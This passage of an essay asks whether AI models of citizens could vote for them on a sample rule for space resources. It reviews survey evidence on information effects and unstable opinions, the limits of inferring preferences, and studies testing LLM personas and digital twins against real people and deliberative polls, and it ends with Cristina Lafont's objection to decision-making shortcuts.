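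A bigger problem is that people who know a lot about politics differ from other people in ways that surveys don't record. Suppose 100 people match on every recorded trait, but 50 are trusting and 50 are suspicious. Among them, 80% of the trusting people and 30% of the suspicious people support a treaty, and learning about it changes nobody's mind. But trusting people follow the news more, so 40 of them are well informed, compared with 10 of the suspicious people. Support is therefore 70% among the well informed and 40% among the rest. The regression would predict that full information raises overall support from 55% to 70%, when the true effect is zero.

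Adding a measure of trust would fix this example, but in practice it is hard to know which variables to add. Ahlstrom-Vij leaves out authoritarian dispositions because knowledge gained early in life may affect whether such a disposition ever develops into political attitudes. That's plausible, but the disposition may also keep people from learning, and researchers can't distinguish the two effects with a single survey.

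An experiment could test how information changes opinions by informing a random half of a sample and leaving the other half alone. Fishkin's Deliberative Polls come close to this. Althaus thinks the weekend they last is too short, because being informed also involves habits of thought and background knowledge that take longer to acquire. He may be right, but if so, a high quiz score reflects years of a particular kind of life, and it is harder to believe that someone else would share the high scorer's opinions after learning the facts.

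The quizzes also measure less than the phrase "fully informed" suggests. A chapter of *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defines people's interests as what they would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living with the consequences of each choice. The referendum analyses counted people as fully informed if they answered six questions correctly, which about a quarter of Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen's sample did. In *Political Knowledge*, Ahlstrom-Vij describes knowledge as a resource that helps people find successful means to their fundamental goals. This is a sensible defense of the quizzes, but a much more modest claim than Mansbridge's.

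The best-informed people can also share errors. Inflation fell from 13.5% to 4.1% between 1980 and 1988, under a Republican president, yet a majority of strong Democrats said in 1988 that it had got worse. Bartels finds that such misperceptions are often most common among people who do well on political quizzes, since following politics closely teaches them what their party wants to be true. Estimating everyone's views as if they had the top quiz score would then spread the error.

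The meaning of the top score can also change over time. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij tested whether knowledge was making less difference to American opinion. *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package* summarizes the result: between 2004 and 2016, the gap between actual and simulated opinion shrank for party preference, immigration, same-sex adoption and gun laws. Ahlstrom-Vij takes this as support for the idea of a "post-truth" era, in which facts have less influence on what people think, though it could also mean that the public had become better informed.

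The method would have very little evidence to draw on for the sample proposal, because it infers what informed people think from the views of some of them, and nobody has yet spent years studying who should own the stars. Someone who can name six foreign leaders is probably only slightly better prepared for the subject than someone who can't.

### Opinions made up on the spot

A regression can correct an opinion only if there is one to correct. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. If s is the share with a fixed view and everyone else answers at random, then

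s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65

which makes s 30%. On this reading, the other 70% had no view at all, and were giving an answer because somebody had asked for one.

Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that Converse was too harsh. Survey questions are often vague, and a person with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently on different days. If so, better questions would remove much of the instability. Even so, people often give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a 1978 survey by George Bishop and colleagues, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a Public Affairs Act that did not exist.

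Surveys can hide the fact that some people have no opinion. *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, a 2024 study, argues that leaving out a "don't know" option produces more random answers and pulls the results toward 50–50, especially among people who know little about politics. If 40 people in 100 have a view and 30 of them support a policy, true support is 75%. If the other 60 have to answer and their random answers split evenly, measured support falls to 60%. A system trained on such answers would treat the random ones as people's opinions.

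John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) argues that most people hold many considerations, some of which conflict, and answer survey questions from whichever ones come to mind rather than at random. A 1948 experiment by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley fits this account. When Americans were asked whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, 37% said yes. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be free to work in the Soviet Union. Both answers could be sincere, because many people disliked communism and also believed in treating both sides alike.

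In that case there seems to be something to extrapolate. On reflection, people would think of both considerations, and many might decide that fairness mattered more. But other people may never have decided how to weigh them, and their conclusion would depend on what happened while they were thinking. The best possible model might give such a person a 55% chance of choosing one side. Ahlstrom-Vij's method adds up probabilities like this, and the total may be quite accurate for a large population. For an individual, though, the probability describes how similar people tend to split, and that person may have no settled verdict to predict.

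For the sample proposal, a system could start from people's general views about fairness and hard work. It would probably have more trouble determining how much weight to give each view, since someone like Ana may not have decided how much inequality she would accept.

### Telling goals from mistakes

More data about each person would not by itself solve these problems. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that even complete knowledge of how someone would behave in every situation is not enough to determine what they want and where they go wrong.

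Imagine that every evening Maya can watch television or read about the three rules for space resources, and she always watches television. At least three explanations fit:

| What Maya wants | How she chooses | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Television | Picks what she wants | Watches television |
| To read | Picks the opposite of what she wants | Watches television |
| Neither in particular | Turns on the television by habit | Watches television |

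Watching her for another thousand evenings wouldn't help, because all three explanations make the same prediction every night.

To put this generally, let R be a person's goals and p the way they turn goals into choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner. What we observe is p(R). Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any set of goals what p would do with the reverse of those goals. Then

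(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a person with the opposite goals and the opposite planner behaves in exactly the same way.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as that people never make mistakes and want precisely what they do, or that they want nothing and just follow a fixed pattern. Describing a real person's biases takes many more details, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this point without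 proving it, but it seems right.

The resulting errors could be large. If a correct guess about Maya's wishes gains her 1 point and a wrong guess loses her 1, guessing wrong leaves her 2 points worse off than guessing right. A system with no idea which she prefers can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves her 1 point worse off on average, or half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a system does, its loss would be at least half of the worst case for some goal it can't rule out.

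A model can still predict what Maya will do tonight, because a perfect model of current opinion needs only p(R). But anyone who wants to correct her errors must first decide what counts as an error.

If we ask Maya and she says she wishes she read more, most of us would conclude that she lacks self-control. That conclusion assumes that people usually mean what they say, because her remark is one more piece of behavior and she may only be trying to sound serious. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice and can't come from observation alone. People make them about one another all the time and often agree, so their result is no reason to give up on understanding each other.

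An interviewer can also let people judge their own desires. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it. This approach judges Fred's hatred by his own standard, which is much better than using one the programmers made up.

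This works less well when people's judgments of themselves are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgments vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. In one study they cite, people who heard arguments about which choice in a puzzle was rational sometimes changed their minds.

Political disagreements are often about whether a preference is a goal or a mistake. Someone who would save nothing for people born in 500 years may have concluded, after careful thought, that the living come first, or may be showing the same impatience that leads people to save too little for retirement. A system that treats the preference as a goal will vote against the trust for future generations, while one that treats it as a mistake will probably vote for the trust. Whoever chooses between these readings for billions of people has great power over the result.

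### Knowing when to stop

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of when extrapolation becomes unreliable, but warned that they were ad hoc and that better theory would probably replace them.

Spread is high when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. A system could estimate it by simulating Ana's reflection 100 times with the arguments in different orders. If she ends up favoring equal shares 95 times, the spread is low. If her verdicts split 40, 35 and 25 among the three rules, it is high. But low spread doesn't mean the prediction is accurate, because the model could be making the same mistake in every run, which only tests against real people can reveal.

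Muddle is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they didn't. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. We could offer this person all three, or explain the contradiction and ask what they want us to do about it. If their answer changes a lot with the wording of the explanation, Arbital suggests using a simpler method, such as letting them choose their own topping. Someone could easily have circular preferences among the three rules for space resources, and the sample proposal would still require casting a vote for them.

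Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about the diamond. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, but then the answer would seem obvious. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should extrapolate no further than the friend would readily agree with, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

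Yudkowsky would let a superintelligence go further than a friend could, but when spread and muddle are too high, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down safely. The sample proposal has no such option, but it could easily add one by having the system return a blank ballot for anyone whose verdict it couldn't predict. If most ballots were blank, it would be more honest to postpone the decision than to let the remaining ones settle it.

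Distance and spread should also count more against taking an action than against preventing one. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would probably be a reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but it wouldn't be a good reason to fill people's lives with it. By this reasoning, uncertain predictions about what people would want might justify blocking a permanent rule for the galaxy, but they would be a poor basis for choosing one.

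### Which idealized self counts

Even if a system could perfectly simulate years of reflection, the result might not show what is good for the actual person. Some theories define a person's good as what they would want if fully informed, but philosophers have long debated whether that is right.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could have all the relevant information at once. To compare two lives, a fully informed person may need to know what each is like from the inside. But part of the experience of spending a life in one small farming community is not knowing the alternatives, and someone who remembers many other lives can't have that experience. A simulation could erase the earlier memories before each new life and restore them all at the end, but remembering a life is different from living it, and it isn't clear how the person should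 weigh one memory against another.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that these experiences could change someone so much that the actual person would have little reason to accept the new person's judgment. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* makes a similar complaint about CEV. After enough education, a hunter-gatherer who wants to be a better hunter might care only about abstract mathematics, but it would be strange to say that the hunter had really wanted mathematics all along.

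One reply is to treat the idealized self as an adviser. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what your informed self would want your actual self to want, since the two may need different things. A commenter on the forum post points out that you can recommend a film to a friend even though you have no desire to see it again. In the same way, the educated hunter could tell the younger one where the game is. This deals with most of the changes in taste but not with changes in moral outlook, because an adviser who has converted to a new religion may sincerely recommend it, and the person receiving the advice may be right to worry about how the conversion happened.

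The next difficulty is that there may be many possible advisers. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that different ways of idealizing a person can lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which is right. If Ana studied property rights first, she might come to see first use as natural and the claims of future people as an exception. If she started with future people, she might see first use as theft from them. The order in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers read just a few short cases influenced their judgments, and years of reading would provide many more opportunities for such influence.

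A system could act only on verdicts that Ana would reach under every reasonable order of study. This is a good rule, similar to what CEV does across people, but applied within one person. It would handle some questions easily, since no plausible education is likely to make Ana want humanity to die out. But it could leave her without a verdict on the questions people argue about most, and someone would still have to decide which orders of study were reasonable.

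David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why we should prefer a person's idealized wishes, those they would have if calm and informed, to their actual ones. We read a thermometer in the shade because direct sunlight distorts its reading of the true temperature. Similarly, if there were a true answer about what is good for people, a calm and informed mind might be better at finding it. But many people are drawn to idealized preferences because they doubt that any such truth exists apart from what people want. Enoch argues that this doubt makes it hard to explain why the informed wishes should count for more than the actual ones.

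Sobel replies in a later paper that people's wishes are already about things as they really are. Fred wants the diamond, so telling him which box it is in helps him get what he wants now, and we don't need a further truth about what is good for him. I think correcting Fred's factual mistakes is easy to defend, but Sobel's reply gives less support to the other parts of CEV, such as thinking faster or becoming the person one wishes to be. Those can change what Fred wants as well as how he gets it, and the best reason to allow such a change is that he would approve of it.

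Carlsmith still sees value in imagining idealized selves, because they can show people considerations they would otherwise miss. But if several of them give conflicting advice, the actual person has to choose which to trust. Ana could learn a lot from reading what 100 simulated versions of herself had concluded and why, but if they split 40, 35 and 25, she would still have to make up her own mind.

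## Testing AI models of citizens against real citizens

Ana would have more reason to trust simulated versions of herself if such models had a good record of predicting real people. Researchers have tested them on tasks of increasing difficulty. The easiest is to match what a population thinks now. It is harder to predict one person's answer to a new question or to reproduce how people change their minds after getting information, and harder still to reproduce how they do so in a discussion. Researchers can also let people inspect the models of themselves and see what they correct.

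### The best results so far

In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. They gave it descriptions of imaginary respondents and the messages and questions from the experiments, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Human forecasters did no better. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't just have memorized the results.

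GPT-4 was better at ranking the effects than at estimating their size. Bickley, an economist, points out that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. An error that large could change the result of a close vote. If 47% of people support a rule and a briefing would raise support to 49%, a model that doubles the effect would predict 51%, and the rule would pass.

Average effects are also easier to predict than differences between people. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A main effect is an average change, such as a message raising support by three points. An interaction is a difference in that change between groups, such as a message persuading parents but nobody else. Citizen models must predict these differences correctly because they are supposed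 to represent particular people.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), which Hidalgo coauthored, tested a version of his proposal. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers compared pairs of proposals from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half the volunteers' choices and traits, such as age, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their traits alone. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models mostly did better than a rule that everyone prefers their own side's proposals. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, a choice that rule can't predict.

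The predictions were especially useful when only a small sample of people's choices was available. The choices of 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised that to about 75%. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also favors using predictions alongside human answers, because it finds simulated respondents unreliable as replacements.

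But all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and college-educated people better than others. Bickley notes that in the American experiments, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. If the direction of the political bias varies between settings, no single correction will remove it. This is a serious problem for the sample proposal, which depends on predicting everyone equally well. The Brazilian tests used older models, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, and newer ones may do better.

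Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use another standard, under which an agent represents someone if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have with the person. They showed that it was feasible to train language models to stand in for members of groups looking for consensus. The standard is sensible for a voting system, but an agent can meet it while misrepresenting its owner. If four people out of five support a plan and an agent wrongly opposes it on behalf of one of them, the plan still passes.

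*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes the best-known models of individuals, agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent that gets 68% right scores 68/80, or 85%. This scoring is fair because nobody should expect a model to match a person's answers more closely than the person does.

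### Matching what people think now

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether models can stand in for a public. The researchers, led from the South Korean university KAIST, used 640 personas, descriptions of imaginary people that each included an age, sex, education, region and life story. Six language models answered eight policy questions as these personas, and the researchers compared the answers with national surveys on the environment and low birthrates.

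The main model, GPT-6-sol, missed the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points, and the six models' averages ranged from 23 to 31. Almost every GPT-6-sol persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, but only 61% of real respondents did. Only 11% of personas preferred tax breaks to cash support for families, compared with 56% of real respondents. Guessing 50% on all eight questions would have missed by only about nine points on average, because real respondents were fairly evenly divided.

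The personas also did poorly at reproducing differences between demographic groups. In 110 comparisons between groups, GPT-6-sol's personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with ten ties. No model matched the direction in more than half of the comparisons.

GPT-6-sol missed by 41 points with no persona and by 30 points with four demographic facts. Adding the full life story didn't help further, leaving the gap at 31 points. The personas also varied too little within groups. On environmental questions with a longer list of options, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same two options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

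The comparison wasn't perfectly fair, because the real respondents had ranked several options while the personas chose between two. But when Jang and colleagues gave the personas the original questionnaires, the gap was still 31 points on the seven comparable questions. American personas' answers differed from American survey results by 33 points.

### Predicting one person's answers

Data about real people ought to work better than invented life stories. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with citizen models built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The questions took more than two hours on average to answer. The researchers then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from politics to privacy, and compared 164 outcomes with the models'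 predictions.

The researchers measured accuracy by how far a prediction was from the person's real answer. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the prediction is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. They also measured whether the models predicted higher answers for people who gave higher answers than others.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
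| --- | --- | --- |
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The models were almost 75% accurate, but a language model with no information about the person scored 73%. Models given the full set of answers were no more accurate than those given the demographic facts. The full set did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people. The models' average answers also differed enough from the real averages that they were only about as accurate as a survey of ten people.

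Part of the gap between these results and the success of the interview agents comes from the choice of measure. Park's group measured correlation across each person's answers, while Peng and colleagues measured it across people. Suppose everyone rates clean water 9 out of 10 and a new tax about 3. A model that predicts 9 and 3 for everybody will match each person's pattern of answers very well but won't show who supports the tax more than others do. Peng and colleagues also warn that outsiders can't check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the data aren't public.

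A system that claims to cast Ana's vote must tell individuals apart, though a poll can sometimes succeed without doing so. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (September 2026) reported that digital twins still didn't replicate the views of the people they represent.

### Changing after information

Jang and colleagues also replayed a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Its members answered a survey before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion session.

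For each of the six models, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of respondents to the first survey, matching the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favored resuming construction.

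| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

Before the agents read anything, their support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. They were better at predicting which groups were more supportive, getting the order right in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons.

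Information raised the real panel's support by about two points but lowered the agents' support in five of the six models, by as much as 28 points. Two models ended up close to the panel at this stage, but only because they had started too high and moved in the wrong direction.

This doesn't contradict the *Nature* study, because a model can rank dozens of messages well on average and still be badly wrong about one of them. But accuracy on average wouldn't be enough for a system that decided a permanent rule from a single prediction. Some of the error may come from the summaries, which were only about 340 Korean characters for each side, while the panel had presentations and study materials. A longer briefing might have moved the agents differently.

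The real panel also changed more than the table suggests, because the table's percentages leave out undecided people. They fell from 36% of the panel before members received the information to 3% at the end. Out of every 100 members, supporters of resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57, and supporters of halting it from about 28 to 39. The undecided people who made up their minds divided in much the same way as those who already had a view.

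When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, so their errors weren't due to missing information about the result. The researchers also changed the plant's name to reduce any effect of that information, but no model came more than two points closer to the panel.

### Changing through discussion

After the simulated debates, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel always had a majority for resuming it. Discussion barely changed the panel's percentage, but it moved the agents' percentages by up to 18 points.

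To test whether the agents were responding to one another, Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise with sealed monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier statements. All six models again ended with a majority for halting, within nine points of the debate results. In separate debates on the Korean survey questions, agents changed sides 41% to 50% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 39% to 44% for agents that heard nobody else. Individual debates and monologues differed somewhat, so other agents had some influence, but most of the changes didn't require them.

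Reading the transcripts wouldn't have revealed this. The agents gave reasons, were polite and increasingly replied to one another's points. But when two other language models graded the main model's transcripts, they scored the monologues at least as high as the debates for reasoning and respect. Debates in which no agent changed sides also scored well.

Jang and colleagues then gave agents the same argument against their position and varied who had supposedly made it. With GPT-6-sol, 75% of agents switched sides when the argument had no name attached, 93% when it appeared as their own previous statement, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. It would be strange for citizens to find an argument so much less convincing because a fellow participant had made it.

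When the researchers added a line telling each agent which side its real respondent had originally chosen, the final results were closer to the panel's, and five of the six models produced a majority for resuming construction. But most of this improvement came from agents taking the side they were given. A citizen model that repeats its owner's starting opinion may be accurate when opinions hardly change, but it can't predict how reflection would change them.

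Another way to judge deliberation is to ask whether people's policy choices come to fit their reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index, or DRI, measures this for a group. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a smaller number of policies, before and after deliberating. Researchers then compare every pair of participants to see whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

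DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

The sum covers all n pairs. C is a participant's ratings of the considerations, and P is their ranking of the policies. The correlation between two people's answers, ρ, ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

For example, Ana and Ben might agree on most considerations, with a correlation of 0.7, but rank the policies in almost unrelated ways, with a correlation of 0.1, so their gap is 0.6. If their gaps with a third person, Maya, are 0.1 and 0.2, the three gaps add up to 0.9 and the group's DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9, or 0.4. A group can get a perfect score of 1 without agreeing, since a pair with opposite views on the considerations and opposite policy rankings has no gap.

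Flechtner analyzed 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, covering 11 model configurations and 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs served as a baseline, repeating the survey without discussion. In the rest, the agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on measures such as respect and justification. But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised the agents' DRI by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The largest gain was on a question about a bridge, while DRI fell on more ethically contested topics such as begging and health care. That is discouraging for the sample proposal, which is mostly about values.

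The AI groups also began with only about a third of the human groups' diversity, measured by the average distance between participants' answers. Human participants moved closer together as they deliberated, while the agents moved slightly apart. The lack of diversity isn't surprising, since most AI groups used one model and gave every agent the same instructions. Mixing models from different companies raised diversity to only about half the human level.

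In a small follow-up more relevant to citizen models, Flechtner sorted real assembly members into five clusters for each of three topics and gave each agent the values of one cluster. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level of about 18.8, but DRI didn't improve across 60 deliberations. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies. In the human assemblies, agreement about policies grew more. A profile based on a cluster can easily become a caricature, which would explain the excessive diversity. The test therefore doesn't rule out better results with models of actual individuals.

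### Letting people correct their models

If a model can't predict its user reliably, the user might still be able to correct it. Habermolt, the platform where agents deliberate for absent users, lets people edit anything their agent writes. Low and colleagues used it to compare opinions that agents wrote from a stored profile alone with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic.

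The opinions written without an interview were more alike, with an average similarity to other opinions in the same discussion of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview. A score of 1 means effectively identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive.

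These figures suggest that the language model was filling gaps with its default views, as expected when a profile contains nothing about the topic. The evidence is weak, though, because only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who chose to be interviewed may have had more unusual views. More varied opinions also aren't necessarily more accurate.

Corrections could show whether an agent had misrepresented its owner, but only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The platform had emailed users every week asking them to review something their agent had done. We can't conclude that the other 83 were satisfied, because some may never have read their agents' opinions. Downs would expect many people not to check, since one agent's opinion rarely affects the result.

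Low and colleagues point out that when a user corrects their agent, the platform can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the user has changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. They suggest asking the user which it was. Correcting a profile also changes only the agent's future contributions, so the user has to find and fix past ones by hand. The agent is meant to save the user work, but it can create more as it joins more discussions.

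### Whether better models would pass

Some of these failures may come from poor test conditions. The Shin-Kori agents had only five facts about each person, and no one should expect age, occupation and party to determine a view on nuclear power. Their discussions were also much shorter than a three-day session with experts and moderators. The individual records from the later surveys aren't public, so nobody can check whether any agent's view changed in the same way as the view of the person it represented.

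Richer profiles have helped less than expected so far. Adding life stories didn't improve the Korean personas, and Peng and colleagues got only a small improvement over demographics from more than 500 answers. Long interviews may provide more useful information because people can explain their reasons. An independent test comparing interview agents with agents given only demographics, on entirely new questions, would help settle this.

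Jang and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. That could have made the agents more impulsive. However, Flechtner's runs included models with reasoning switched on, and all of them showed low diversity. Flechtner also cites a comparison of 54 models with 526 assembly members, in which the models averaged a DRI of 0.18 and people 0.34. Most of the models performed on par with people, but the newest reasoning models did not consistently do better than the others. Newer models weren't always better in the Korean survey test either, where GPT-6-sol missed by 31 points and the older GPT-4.1-mini by 30.

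Training models on human answers is more promising than only giving them instructions, as Jang and colleagues and Flechtner did. The successful Brazilian models learned from people's choices. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and found that they made better predictions about studies they hadn't seen. With enough data from deliberative polls, similar training might produce a model that predicts how people change their minds over a weekend.

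### Verdicts that nobody has reached

That method works only where there are human answers to learn from and test against. Nobody has yet reached a reflective verdict on the sample proposal, so there is nothing to compare a prediction with.

Two models of Ana could both match her present opinions, predict her answers to new questions and reproduce how she changed her mind at a deliberative poll, yet disagree about what she would favor after five years of study. One might predict equal shares and the other the trust for future generations. Both fit all the evidence, so anyone choosing between them has to assume something about how five years of thought would change her. Better scores on the tests above wouldn't remove the need for that assumption, because the tests don't measure that change.

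Asking today's Ana wouldn't settle it, just as asking today's Fred wouldn't. If she accepts the trust after reading the model's reasons, those reasons may have persuaded her of something she would never have concluded on her own.

Researchers could get some evidence by having a model make predictions about people who are about to study a subject for years, such as new philosophy students, and checking the predictions later. This test would be much harder than any so far, and a model that passed it would deserve to be taken seriously. But students choose their subjects and learn from particular teachers, so the result might not apply to people who would never have enrolled.

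A panel drawn by lot would solve the problem of self-selection. If 500 people studied the three rules for three years, and a model had correctly predicted most of their conclusions, we would have good reason to trust its predictions of what other people would think after the same study. We would still have to guess what they would think after thirty years. And we wouldn't need the model to estimate how the whole public would divide after three years, because the panel's own conclusions would show that to within about four percentage points.

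## Checking whether citizens could endorse decisions made by their models

Even if a panel or a well-tested model showed how the public would divide after three years of study, the actual public would still hold its old views and would have to live under the resulting rule. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this makes it undemocratic to let such a panel decide, however good its conclusions are.

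### How the shortcut objection works

The shortcut objection is Lafont's charge that a procedure which bypasses citizens' own judgment asks them to obey blindly. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), Lafont directs it at minipublics with the power to make binding decisions. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Laws coerce people. Citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse those laws as their own instead of merely obeying them.
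2. A minipublic starts out as a fair sample of the public, so its members' views match everyone else's.
3. The members then learn about the issue and deliberate, and many change their minds. If they didn't, an ordinary poll would do just as well.
4. Everyone else misses the information and the discussion, and mostly keeps their old views.
5. The members still disagree with one another. People outside can't assume that they would have joined the majority, because the minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion.
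6. So a binding decision asks people outside to obey without any reason to think they would have chosen it.

Lafont argues that supporters of such panels can't answer the objection by changing their justification. If a panel should decide because it judges well, it needn't be a random sample of citizens, since experts or foreigners might judge better. If it should decide because it resembles the public, it loses that justification as its members' views change. People may not notice, because the members began as ordinary citizens, and Lafont warns that they could become "the ultimate usurpers".

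In an interview with Marshall, *The Crisis of Democracy*, Lafont explains why endorsement matters. People want to feel at home in their society, and they don't want the law to make them take part in what they consider unjust. Governments also need people's cooperation. Protecting public health in a pandemic takes millions of people willing to get vaccinated and wear masks, and a government that has persuaded only 500 panel members may find that few others cooperate. A rule for the galaxy would need cooperation for thousands of years.

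Lafont also answers the argument from rational ignorance. Opponents of votes for women once had plenty of evidence that women knew little about politics. The evidence was accurate, since women had little access to education or political life. But the opponents were wrong to conclude that women should accept being ruled by men, because the remedy was to change women's situation. This is a good reply to anyone who treats ignorance as a reason to exclude people. It is less effective against Downs, who thought public ignorance was harmful and whose inequality applies to educated voters too.

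### Three meanings of "blind"

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont distinguishes three ways in which deference can be blind.

| Kind of blindness | What the person lacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | Any reason to expect the decision to match what they would conclude on reflection | Choosing a representative by tossing a coin |
| Reflective | Any reason at all to follow this person or group | Following whoever spoke last |
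| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | Following a charity whose values one shares, without knowing its field |

Lafont objects only to political blindness, so her objection doesn't rule out voting cues. The Californians who knew little about the insurance measures but knew what insurers wanted had a reason to expect that their votes would serve their own aims. Voters need such a reason to avoid blindness, but it can be weak or even mistaken.

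Someone can also think carefully about whom to follow and still be politically blind. Suppose Ben obeys a committee because he believes it is usually right about justice. He has a reason to defer, but for all he knows, its next decision will go against everything he values.

Lafont replies that even if Ben values correct decisions above all else, he couldn't make the decision his own without knowing the reasons for it: "You may blindly obey decisions but you cannot blindly make them your own." If he learns only that editing the genes of human embryos is permissible, he can't tell whether that is because it is harmless or because the benefits to many people outweigh the risks to a few. The second reason would commit him to accepting similar risks elsewhere.

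### Replies to Lafont

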